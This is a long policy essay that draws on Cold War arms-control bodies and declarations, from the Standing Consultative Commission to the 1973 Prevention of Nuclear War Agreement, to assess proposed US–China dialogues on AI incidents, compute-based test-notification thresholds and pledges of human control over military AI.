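Neither text was complete. The ABM Treaty required the two sides to destroy surplus equipment "under agreed procedures" but did not include the procedures. Each side also relied mainly on satellites to check the other, and a satellite can show a new hole in the ground without showing its purpose. In 1973 American analysts found Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design, which would have broken the freeze if they were for missiles. The Soviets explained that they were launch-control posts, and by 1977 the United States had enough intelligence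 to agree. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) covers the case and includes testimony from two American commissioners and a State Department list of disputes.

The United States had proposed a permanent forum for such questions in 1969, and the Soviet Union had accepted. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty gave the commission the job of considering compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The commission would also consider amendments and agree on how to dismantle weapons. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, an agreed statement attached to the treaty obliged the two sides to discuss limits in the commission if either created missile defenses that used new physical principles.

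The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972), which set up the commission that December, added the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement to its duties, giving consultations under that agreement a regular forum. In 1975 and 1976 the commissioners negotiated a protocol to speed up the agreement's urgent notices.

### How the commission worked

Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's 1973 regulations, the commissioners took turns chairing and could send each other messages between sessions. Neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, told the senators that this rule gave no one a veto over what his government chose to release.

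Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, testified that the commission spent the overwhelming part of its time putting the agreements into practice. It spent little on accusations. In 1974 it completed detailed rules for dismantling launchers. The owner had four months to dismantle a launcher so thoroughly that restoring it would take longer than building a new one.

Early in 1976 the Soviet Union missed that deadline on 41 launchers. It admitted this before the Americans could raise the matter, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed to send no more replacement missile submarines on sea trials until it finished. Graybeal called the delay the only clear Soviet violation he knew of, though it broke the commission's rules and not the limit on working launchers. The columnist Jack Anderson reported that Moscow also missed the June date, but according to the State Department's account, Moscow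 met it.

### Two complaints from the 1970s

The ABM Treaty barred both sides from testing anti-aircraft equipment against long-range missiles, because a country could otherwise turn its air defenses into a nationwide missile defense. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw what looked like a radar from the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft system tracking ballistic missiles as they came down on a test range. The radar could have been part of an attempt to upgrade the SA-5, or it could have been measuring the test flights. The United States had weakened its own case in April 1972 by stating that it would not object to radars used for measurement or range safety.

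The Americans raised the matter in the commission in 1975. The Soviets denied any forbidden test and argued that the treaty did not restrict measuring radars. The tracking stopped soon afterward, without Moscow having to admit a violation or Washington having to prove one.

The other complaint came from the Soviets, who objected that American shelters hid missile silos from their satellites. From 1973 the United States put prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet over some of its silos during building work, for up to four weeks at a time. The Americans replied that the shelters kept out the weather, but in 1977 they cut the size by almost half. The Soviets were still dissatisfied, and in May 1979, near the end of the talks on a second SALT treaty, the United States stopped using the shelters.

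The commission handled these cases well partly because each government could end a suspicious practice without giving up much. Buchheim said the Soviets insisted on raising about as many complaints as they received. One concerned 177 abandoned American launchers, some of which the US government had sold. Senator Frank Church said that one in his state, Idaho, held pesticides. An American delegation to an AI body should likewise expect China to raise about as many questions as the Americans do.

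### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Under the ABM Treaty, new radars for early warning of missile attack had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. A large radar deep inside the country could help guide a nationwide missile defense. In July 1983 the United States detected one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. General Richard Ellis, then the American commissioner, told his counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that it violated the treaty. The Soviet Union claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, but a classified American study found it unsuitable for that, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*.

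Like opponents of arms control, several of the treaty's supporters criticized Moscow in print over the radar, including Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the treaty, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2019). The commission still could not settle the matter. Both sides knew what the radar looked like, so exchanging information would not help, and the only real remedy was to tear down a 30-story building, which no commissioner could order.

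The dispute moved to the foreign ministers and became part of larger bargains. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that in July 1988 the Soviets offered to dismantle the radar if Washington would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. In September 1989 Gorbachev dropped all conditions because he wanted a treaty reducing long-range weapons. The next month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation". Shevardnadze had told the Americans privately that it was an early-warning radar on a site chosen for convenience and cost. Demolition began in 1990, nearly seven years after the radar's discovery.

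### Whether privacy hid violations

By then the commission had lost much of its standing in Washington. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece by a former arms control official, quotes this remark and argues that Weinberger himself had made the commission useless by ordering Ellis to accuse the Soviets there and forbidding him to explore the doubtful cases with them.

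Weinberger exaggerated the secrecy. Six congressional committees received every understanding the commission reached, and in 1979 the State Department published a list of the disputes. The senators at the 1979 hearing had a stronger reason to worry, because American officials decided among themselves which suspicions to raise in Geneva, and Congress did not see the minutes of those discussions. Senator John Glenn thought that a president who had just spent months promoting a treaty would be reluctant to report violations of it. Graybeal disagreed because he thought an unresolved suspicion would fester and undermine the treaty.

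The case for privacy is that governments are more willing to hear complaints and change course when they aren't being accused in public. Buchheim said that the Soviets would tolerate almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to it in public. A government can also quietly drop a practice that it would have to defend if newspapers were calling it a crime. Jerry Everard, in a thesis chapter on the commission (Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*), argues that public charges of cheating in the early 1980s left the commission less room to resolve them.

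The record fits this argument but does not prove it. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported that before Reagan took office, the Soviets had either explained or stopped the practices Washington challenged. But those practices were easier to give up than a giant radar, and the radar at Krasnoyarsk might have stood just as long if the dispute had stayed private in Geneva. Public pressure may even have helped get it dismantled.

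An AI body could keep its discussions private and publish a short list of settled cases every year. The Soviets complained when Washington released a paper on compliance in 1978, but they kept attending the Commission's meetings. The list would give legislators some way to tell whether the body was settling disputes or leaving them unresolved.

### The proposed AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

The closest AI equivalent is the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, a standing body that Godek and Elmgren propose, modeled on the US–China maritime talks. Representatives appointed by each government would lead a coordinating group. Under it, subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry would discuss military and civilian questions. Existing military channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, such as drones. The governments would introduce these arrangements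 in phases.

Godek and Elmgren think such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. But regular meetings are weak evidence of success. The Standing Consultative Commission kept meeting twice a year through the early 1980s, when by most accounts it settled very little.

The larger difficulty is that the commission had agreements to carry out. Buchheim said that any question to the Soviets had to concern the terms of an existing agreement, because simply asking what they were doing somewhere "would lead to madness". By contrast, Washington and Beijing have not yet published any duty to report. The table compares the proposed dialogue's four functions with the commission's work and suggests what each function could achieve in the meantime.

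| Function of the AI dialogue | Nearest work of the 1972 commission | What it could do before any duty exists |
|---|---|---|
| Develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents | Agreeing how to apply the treaties' terms | Try out draft definitions on incidents that are already public |
| Share information routinely | Receiving information that each side volunteered | Nearly everything |
| Set up procedures for incident notices | Writing the dismantling rules and the protocol on urgent notices | Draft the formats and run drills |
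| Consult after an incident and review it | Considering compliance questions | Ask for an explanation, without claiming a breach |

The best first task is probably to settle the definitions, because engineers from both countries could test them on public cases, such as the Hugging Face break-in, without revealing secrets.

The commission could not resolve every dispute over definitions, however. The Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviets refused to define "heavy". On the last day of the talks the Americans announced their own definition. Moscow then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missile it replaced. The United States raised the matter in the commission early in 1975, nearly two years after the first test flight, because analysts had needed time to measure the missile and officials had then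 argued over how to proceed. The commission did not settle the question, and it went to the negotiators of the second SALT treaty, who defined the boundary by weight.

Graybeal concluded that negotiators should settle their own disputes instead of writing that the commission would work them out. If Washington and Beijing agree to report "serious" incidents but leave the definition to the dialogue, they will have to argue about it there. It would be better to start with a definition that both sides accept, even a narrow one, and adjust it.

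### Revising a threshold that has gone out of date

For AI, a standing body could be most useful for adjusting an agreement. Leaders can't hold a summit to reopen it every time a new model appears, but two commissioners with a narrow mandate can change a number in it.

The draft accident agreement, for example, calls for 72 hours' notice of any large test in which AI agents can reach the open internet. Suppose the two governments define a large test as one that uses a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, because in January only models of that size can break into a well-defended network by themselves. Suppose also that developers learn to get the same ability from a third as much computation each year. (These figures are invented.) The size of the smallest dangerous model after *t* years is then

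$$T(t) = 10^{26} \times 3^{-t}$$

The figure falls to about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by July and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ by the next January. A laboratory could then test a model trained with twice that much compute, and able to break into a Chinese network, on the open internet, and neither government would violate the agreement if no one warned Beijing.

The commissioners should set the threshold for the end of the coming period, because if they meet in January and July and match it to the models of that day, it will be too high again within weeks. In January they would choose 5.8 × 10²⁵, which would cover some harmless tests at first but miss no dangerous ones before July if the forecast holds. If developers instead cut the computation a dangerous model needs by a factor of five a year, the smallest such model in July will need only 4.5 × 10²⁵, and the threshold will miss dangerous models between the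 two figures. Either commissioner should therefore be able to call a special session, as under the 1972 memorandum.

The procedure might work like this:

1. The agreement itself contains the duty to announce large tests and a range, say from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP, within which the commissioners may move the threshold.
2. Before each session, engineers on each side try their own models on a mock network that both countries have built to the same design.
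3. Each commissioner proposes a threshold without explaining which models led to it, and the lower of the two takes effect.
4. No session may cut the threshold by more than half, so neither side can bury the other in notices.
5. If the two sides don't meet, the threshold falls by the forecast amount anyway.

The range matters because of domestic law. Graybeal testified that Congress received the 1974 dismantling rules for information only, because they added no new limits. A lower threshold, however, would require more laboratories to report, so legislators would want to know in advance how low it could go.

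Proposing a number instead of test results only partly protects secrets. If Beijing suddenly asked for a much lower threshold, Washington would suspect that Chinese developers had found a cheaper way to train strong models. A commissioner might therefore keep quiet to protect a discovery, and the threshold would stay too high until the other side made the same discovery. The automatic cut limits the damage. It also prevents a government that walks out over Taiwan or tariffs from freezing an obsolete number. The 1972 commission had no such rule, and either side could stop a change by withholding consent.

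A precise threshold can also be evaded. Graybeal argued that if the ABM Treaty had spelled out exactly what counted as a forbidden test, the Soviets could have designed their tests around the wording. A developer who wants to avoid giving notice could likewise train a model just under the threshold. So the agreement should also include a general duty to announce any test that the other side could easily mistake for an attack, whatever the size of the model. Laboratories could follow the threshold without asking anyone, and the commissioners could argue in private about the cases it missed.

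## Statements of principle: the 1972 Basic Principles and the 1973 Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement

The 1972 Basic Principles of Relations and the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War are declaratory accords, in which governments state intentions or shared principles but accept few duties that anyone could check. They gave officials almost nothing to apply, whereas the Standing Consultative Commission had precise terms, such as a four-month deadline for dismantling a launcher. The public US–China statements about human control of AI are also declaratory, and some of them are not in any shared text.

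### What each side wanted in 1972

President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet party leader, signed the twelve Basic Principles in Moscow on 29 May 1972. The full text is in The American Presidency Project's *Basic Principles of Relations*. The two countries promised to "do their utmost to avoid military confrontations" and always to show restraint toward each other. They agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with these aims, and accepted "peaceful coexistence" and "the principle of equality" as the basis of their relations.

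Four days before Nixon signed the Basic Principles, the US and Soviet navies had promised not to stage mock attacks on each other's ships. A captain could see whether the other navy kept that promise, but nobody could measure the restraint that the principles called for. When Nixon signed them, American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and American mines were blocking its main harbor.

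Moscow cared most about equality. The Soviet Union had only recently caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and its leaders wanted Washington to acknowledge their new standing in writing. In *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations* (February 1973), Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on the United States, contrasted the clause on unilateral advantage with the old American belief in "military superiority". He called the result a "contractual formulation" of the move away from the Cold War, a stronger description than most Americans would have accepted. Status may also explain why American officials compared the Soviet request with the principles Nixon had agreed with Beijing three months earlier. The two governments' UN ambassadors, Malik and Bush (1972), had the text circulated as a Security Council document through their *Letter dated 2 June 1972*.

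Washington wanted a standard for criticizing Soviet behavior in regional conflicts. Kissinger told reporters in Moscow that the Basic Principles were a road map and that neither side would follow it automatically. In his memoirs he described them as a yardstick, not a legal contract. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* is much harsher, arguing that Washington accepted a Soviet draft without significant changes, that the text "papered over" the conflicting interests behind the rivalry, and that it was bound to disappoint.

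Both views can be right. The June 1973 principles for further arms talks repeated the language on equal security and unilateral advantage, according to the text the United Nations published, but that does not show that the two sides agreed on what the language forbade.

### From a ban on nuclear use to a duty to consult

In 1972 Moscow also offered Kissinger a text in which the two countries would renounce using nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger thought it a dangerous maneuver. NATO expected to lose a long conventional war in Europe, so it relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first. Kissinger wrote that when he asked how the pledge would work in a European war, Ambassador Dobrynin replied that the two powers could still use nuclear weapons on their allies' territory but not on each other's. Such an arrangement would have confirmed the worst fears of the West German and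 Polish governments.

Kissinger did not want to refuse outright while other negotiations were going well, so he spent a year changing the proposal. The final text, signed in Washington on 22 June 1973, makes removing the danger of nuclear war "an objective" of both countries' policies. Its firmer promise, in Article II, covers force of any kind. Each party will "proceed from the premise" that it will refrain from threatening or using force against the other, the other's allies or any other country, in circumstances that may endanger peace. A Soviet invasion of West Germany would violate that premise, and NATO could still threaten to respond with nuclear weapons. Article VI also protects the parties' existing obligations to their allies.

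Article IV of the *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* contains the agreement's one operational duty. If there appears to be a risk of nuclear conflict between the two parties, between one of them and another country, or because of a quarrel among countries outside the agreement, the parties must "immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert the risk.

Article IV is more demanding than the 1971 accidents agreement, under which consultations take place only by mutual agreement. But it does not specify a channel, rank or deadline for consultations, and it leaves each government to judge when a risk exists. It also does not limit what either side's forces may do during the talks. Kissinger later called the outcome "marginally useful" and doubted that it had been "worth the effort".

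### How Beijing and the allies read it

Chinese leaders saw the agreement as collusion. Kissinger had told them about the Soviet draft well before the signing, partly to prove he was hiding nothing. He argued that Article II would protect China, because a Soviet attack on any country would now break a promise to Washington, but they still objected. In August 1973 Premier Zhou Enlai told a Communist Party congress that the two superpowers colluded as well as competed, and that the collusion only served the competition.

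Article IV gave Beijing a specific reason for suspicion. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border four years earlier. If they fought again and the crisis turned nuclear, Article IV would require Moscow to discuss it with Washington but would give China no part in the talks. The promise to consult could therefore look like a claim to settle other countries' wars.

The European allies worried instead that Washington might hesitate to defend them with nuclear weapons or would talk to Moscow first. The strength of their concern depended partly on how they had been told about the negotiations. The British diplomat Thomas Brimelow secretly drafted much of the American text, so London knew the wording was harmless. France and West Germany learned of the talks later, and most other NATO governments only shortly before the signing. The French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, became the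 best-known critic of what he saw as joint rule by the superpowers.

The US–China talks on AI could produce similar complaints. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump's November trip raised new questions among US allies about how close he had become to Xi. Washington could reassure them by showing them drafts early, as Kissinger did with London, but it would need to show the drafts to more than one ally.

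### The war of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, fifteen weeks after the signing of the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement. Both had told Moscow that war was coming. The Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out but did not warn Washington. Americans who already distrusted détente called this a breach of both agreements. In Moscow's defense, Brezhnev had told Nixon in June that a war was likely without a settlement, and a specific warning would have betrayed his allies' plans. The two superpowers then flew weapons to opposite sides.

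The two governments did consult. Kissinger went to Moscow on 20 October at Brezhnev's invitation, and within two days they had agreed on a ceasefire resolution that the Security Council adopted. Both men had reason to meet even without Article IV, though the agreement may have made it easier for Brezhnev to invite Kissinger.

The ceasefire soon broke down, and Israeli forces surrounded an Egyptian army. On the evening of 24 October Dobrynin read Kissinger a letter in which Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops together to enforce the truce and said that Moscow would have to consider acting alone if Washington refused. Kissinger and a few other officials met while Nixon slept, and shortly before midnight they raised the alert level of US forces around the world, including the nuclear forces. The reply to Brezhnev, which reached Dobrynin at about 5:40 the next morning, warned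 that unilateral action would violate the 1972 principles and Article II of the 1973 agreement.

The United States responded to a Soviet threat by alerting its forces first and answering almost six hours later. Kissinger wanted Moscow to notice the alert before the message arrived. Article IV did not forbid this sequence, but it is hard to call it urgent consultation. The allies learned of the alert only after the decision, although many American forces were based on their soil.

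The crisis eased on 25 October, when Egypt asked for a UN force instead and Moscow accepted one without superpower troops. Kissinger credited the alert. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's meetings during the war, later wrote that its members had never intended to send troops, in which case the alert deterred nothing. By either account, the agreements played little part in easing the crisis.

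The promise about unilateral advantage fared even worse. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the American effort to reduce Soviet influence in the Middle East had been advancing "under the cover of détente". Both he and Moscow, which was arming Egypt and Syria, were pursuing the kind of advantage that the 1972 text called inconsistent with its aims.

The night of the alert also shows that a duty to consult through an AI incident channel needs a rule about what each side will refrain from doing while it waits for an answer. The draft incident rules suggested earlier give a government 12 hours to reply to a question about an unexplained intrusion. The side that asked could promise not to retaliate during those hours unless the damage was still spreading. Without such a promise, a government could strike back first and still satisfy the duty to consult by sending a message afterward.

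### Human control in 2024 and 2026

The statements on AI began in November 2024 with one sentence, in which Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The table compares what the two governments have published about human control since then and includes spoken remarks by American officials.

| Date | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
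| November 2024 | Humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same point, in nearly the same words |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | In the readout of the leaders' meeting: continued dialogue on risks and benefits, joint prevention of misuse and abuse, and "AI must be kept under human control". A separate text promises the channel |
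| November 2026 | Bessent, on television: no major military operation without a human involved | Both sides should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control |

The 2024 sentence is the only one of the three that both governments wrote down in matching terms. In September 2026 the language on human control came from the Chinese side. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. Lonergan thinks the Chinese wording echoes the 2024 sentence, but the two differ in scope. The 2024 sentence covers a single decision that a president or party leader would make, while the Chinese wording covers every AI system in the world and doesn't specify which humans would have control or what kind.

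Bessent described the November understanding to CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting, and his wording, as quoted by AsiaOne, varied. He first said that humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

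Many warships carry a gun with an automatic setting that fires at incoming missiles without human approval. The first version would prohibit using that setting, but the other two would allow it. Under the last version, an officer could approve the start of an operation and then let machines choose every target.

Beijing's account does not confirm any of these versions. Xi's remarks, as Global Times (2026) relays them from the state news agency Xinhua, concern AI in general and do not mention military decisions. They are consistent with what Bessent said, but also with there being no agreement on military AI. No written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, and China does not seem to have replied publicly to Bessent by the end of November.

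Trump, Xi and Putin agreed on a joint declaration, issued in Shenzhen on 19 November. It included the 1985 Reagan–Gorbachev line that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The three governments published similar versions that differed mainly in the order of the names (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The declaration covered UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*), but not AI.

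There are innocent explanations. The declaration had a third signatory, and the American and Chinese staffs may have run out of time to draft a separate text. But Washington has previously reported more agreement than Beijing would confirm. In September the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), although Beijing's text kept "AI".

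On 20 November, Trump added to the uncertainty by announcing that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding on military decisions would work. For now, Bessent's account is best treated as one participant's report of a conversation.

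### Are such statements empty?

Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the Shenzhen declaration, according to The Korea Times. The same is true of every statement in the table. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), Christopher Ford, a former senior State Department official for arms control, calls the 2024 sentence "low-hanging fruit" because leaders are very unlikely to let a computer make their most important decision anyway.

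Ford notes one exception, the Soviet Perimeter system, which was apparently designed to launch the country's remaining missiles if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the General Staff. He also thinks a country already in an all-out nuclear war might see some logic in letting AI find and destroy the enemy's remaining weapons, though he acknowledges that this would hardly be consistent with the 2024 statement. The sentence therefore has some content, since it rules out something a serious strategist can imagine wanting.

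A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is still weak evidence of a rival's intentions, because a government that secretly planned to automate its launches would probably sign too. Suppose Washington is 80% sure that Beijing intends to keep humans in charge. Suppose also that a Chinese government with that intention would sign 95% of the time, and one without it 85% of the time. Signing would raise Washington's confidence only to about 82%, while refusing would lower it to 57%. With these invented numbers, the pledge is worth seeking mainly because a refusal would be a warning. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match the declarations on human control that Washington, London and Paris had already made. Beijing agreed six months later, which removed one reason for worry but didn't prove much about its plans.

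China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first raises the same difficulty, because other governments cannot check it and many American officials doubt it.

### A rule for officials to invoke

A stronger argument for declaratory accords is that officials can cite them in internal debates. If a Chinese officer proposed a fully automatic launch system, a colleague could answer that Xi had promised the opposite, and few officials would want to contradict him. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the statement this way, but such arguments would be secret. The statement adds less in the United States, where human control was already policy and Congress put a similar principle into a defense law in December 2024.

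A sentence can help an official stop something only if it is specific enough to rule that thing out. The 2024 sentence is specific enough, but "AI must be kept under human control" mostly is not, because the designer of almost any weapon can point to a human who could switch it off. Vaguer statements are more useful to diplomats. In July 2026, asked by a journalist about possible AI talks, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said Beijing was willing to implement the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). That gives officials in both capitals permission to meet, which is useful in a system where nobody acts before the top leader does.

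### Words that hide a disagreement

The most serious objection to declaratory accords is that they can do harm, because each side may believe the other has accepted its interpretation. Moscow took "peaceful coexistence" to mean that the superpowers would avoid war with each other while it continued to support revolutions abroad. Many Americans thought the 1972 principles promised restraint there too. When Soviet weapons and Cuban troops helped one side win power in Angola in 1975 and 1976, these Americans thought Moscow had broken its promise, but Moscow did not. By the spring of 1976, President Ford had stopped using the word "détente". The principles did not cause the dispute over Angola, but they let Americans accuse Moscow of bad faith as well as ambition.

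The two governments could also read "human control" differently. Lonergan points out that Beijing sees AI's dangers partly as threats to the Communist Party's rule, so a Chinese official may consider a chatbot that spreads forbidden political views to be out of control. An American official signing the same words would probably be thinking of weapons or runaway agents.

The gap may be widest in the military cases that Bessent had in mind. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. The American military wants much the same. Ford cites a report that an operator using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, could approve up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. He says he cannot judge from outside whether such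 operators are a "rubber stamp" or simply better at their work, and a foreign government would have the same difficulty.

Ford expects the greater nuclear danger to come from conventional war. An AI system choosing targets for a conventional campaign might select a command post that also controls nuclear missiles, and a hurried officer might approve it. Because a human was involved, the strike would satisfy Bessent's version of the understanding, but it could still convince the other side that a nuclear attack had begun.

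Tianjiao Jiang's proposal for a joint definition of "meaningful human control" is meant to close gaps like these, but agreeing on a general definition could take years. The two governments could start by each saying whether a human has meaningful control in a few specific cases, such as an automatic gun on a warship, an officer who approves 80 targets an hour, and a commander who launches a drone swarm without choosing its targets. If their answers differed, they would discover before a crisis that they interpret the same words differently.

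Chinese analysts thought in May that the leaders might discuss the 2024 understanding in more detail, the South China Morning Post reported. The December meeting in Miami gives the leaders another chance to do so. Washington could ask Beijing to publish Bessent's last sentence as a joint text. If Beijing agreed, both militaries would have a rule to interpret, and if it declined, Washington would know not to plan as though the rule existed.

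## Whether such deals need strategic parity and détente

Five of the eight Cold War agreements were made between September 1971 and June 1973. The Soviet Union had just reached strategic parity with the United States, or rough equality in long-range nuclear forces, and both governments were pursuing détente, a deliberate easing of tension. If the agreements depended on those two conditions, the AI talks have poor prospects, because the United States is ahead of China in AI and the two governments are still in dispute over chips.

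### The argument from parity

The pessimistic argument has four steps:

1. A superpower restrains itself only when it no longer expects to win by carrying on.
2. Washington and Moscow reached that point around 1970, when Soviet forces caught up, and signed their main agreements soon afterward.
3. In AI one side is ahead, and both still think they could win.
4. Agreements like those of the 1970s will therefore have to wait until the two sides are level.

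The Chinese scholar Wu, in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, describes 1945 to 1972 as a period of unconstrained arms racing. He argues that the 1960s treaties against nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons did not really restrict either superpower's arsenal. In his account, limits began once each side could survive a first strike and still destroy the other, so neither could win a war.

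The years before 1972 support his view. In December 1966 President Johnson decided to develop missile defenses but to put off deploying them until he had tried to negotiate limits with Moscow. The Soviet Union, which still had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, turned him down in June 1967. It agreed to talk a year later, when it was catching up fast, but its invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until November 1969.

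### The arsenals in 1963, 1972 and 1987

The table counts land-based and submarine-based missiles, and warheads of every kind. The United States has declassified its warhead totals. The Soviet totals are Western estimates and could be wrong by thousands.

| Year | US long-range missiles | Soviet long-range missiles | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | about 650 | about 200 | about 28,000 | about 4,000 |
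| 1972 | about 1,700 | about 2,000 | about 26,500 | about 14,500 |
| 1987 | about 1,650 | about 2,350 | about 23,600 | about 40,000 |

Parity in 1972 meant that neither side could escape devastating retaliation, even though their forces differed in number. The Soviet Union had more missiles, while the United States had more bombers and roughly twice as many warheads on its long-range forces. The Interim Agreement of that year allowed the Soviet Union 2,347 missiles and the United States 1,710. The disparity infuriated Senator Henry Jackson, who attached to Congress's approval of the agreement a demand that future agreements rest on equality.

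By that standard the United States may already have been vulnerable in 1963. The Soviet Union had two hundred missiles, a third as many as the United States, but a few dozen of them could have destroyed the largest American cities.

The 1972 limits also came from a trade between unequal sides. According to Wu, Moscow mainly feared an American breakthrough in missile defense, while Washington mainly feared the growth in Soviet missiles. Each accepted a limit in the area where it was strong, or might soon be, in exchange for a limit in the area where it was weak.

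### Why the two governments wanted détente

Parity was only one reason for détente. In 1969 the United States had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam, and Nixon hoped that Moscow, which armed North Vietnam, would press Hanoi to settle. This gave him a reason to seek good relations with the Soviets, though he overestimated their influence over Hanoi.

The Soviet Union wanted West Germany to accept Europe's postwar borders. West Germany would not ratify a treaty accepting them until Moscow guaranteed access to West Berlin, the site of two earlier crises. The four occupying powers signed a Berlin agreement on 3 September 1971, less than four weeks before the accidents agreement.

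Moscow also needed trade. After a bad harvest in 1972, it bought roughly a quarter of the American wheat crop, and it wanted Western credit and technology. Congress, led by Senator Henry Jackson, then tied normal trade terms to freer emigration for Soviet Jews, and in January 1975 Moscow rejected the trade agreement it had signed.

Both governments wanted to spend less on weapons. Soviet military spending probably exceeded a tenth of national output. Wu notes that residents near the planned US missile defense sites objected to the nuclear-armed interceptors, and opposition grew in Congress. The one US site that opened ran from October 1975 to February 1976.

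The American opening to China added pressure on Moscow. After Kissinger's secret visit to Beijing in July 1971, Nixon announced that he would go too. Moscow had been slow to commit to a summit, but it invited him in August. By then the working groups on nuclear accidents had settled their main issues, so the rivalry over China can explain the Moscow summit much better than it explains the accidents agreement.

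None of these motives had much to do with preventing accidents. They gave two leaders reasons to meet and to want something to sign.

### Eight agreements and three conditions

| Agreement | Parity | Political climate | Recent scare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | No, the United States was far ahead | Brief thaw | Cuban missile crisis, eight months earlier |
| Accidents Measures, 1971 | Roughly | Détente | None between the two countries |
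| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Roughly | Détente | Collisions from 1967, and two Soviet deaths in 1970 |
| Standing Consultative Commission, 1972 | Roughly | Détente | None |
| Basic Principles, 1972 | Roughly | Détente | None |
| Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | Roughly | Détente | None |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Yes | Recovery from the tension of 1979–85 | Korean airliner and Able Archer, 1983 |
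| Dangerous Military Activities, 1989 | Yes | Cold War ending | Nicholson's death, 1985 |

Parity was present in seven of the eight cases, a scare in four and an improving relationship in all eight. The two countries agreed to the hotline without parity, so a risk-reduction agreement doesn't need it. It doesn't need détente either, because détente had collapsed by the time Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and the two countries still reached agreements in 1987 and 1989. Those two came as relations warmed again under Gorbachev, however, so the safer conclusion is that new agreements need some easing of tension.

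Even that conclusion is shaky. The table includes only signed agreements, and a fair test would also count failed attempts. The agreements may also have partly caused the better relations, since the hotline was part of the thaw of 1963. It is also a stretch to call a death in 1985 a recent scare for an agreement of 1989.

The winter of 1983–84 is a better test of whether such deals need détente. At the end of 1983, NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles. Talks on adding fax machines to the hotline continued and led to an agreement in July 1984. With the same arsenals and the same poor relations, the two governments could agree on a communications link but not on arms limits. However, the fax machines only improved an existing link, and the next new risk-reduction agreement took another three years.

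### What parity explains and what fear explains

In the earlier example of a missile that exploded in its silo, the government had reason to report the accident regardless of how many missiles either side had. Missile numbers do affect the temptation to cheat on a cap, because the gain from secret missiles depends on how the two forces compare and on what a few hundred more would achieve.

Superiority can still weaken a side's reason to report. If one side were so strong that a war would do it only a tenth as much damage, the chance of a misreading would have to reach 5%, instead of 0.5%, to make a report worthwhile. So risk reduction requires that both sides could be badly hurt. That was true in 1963, even though Kennedy had three times as many missiles as Khrushchev. He had spent the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis trying to avoid using them.

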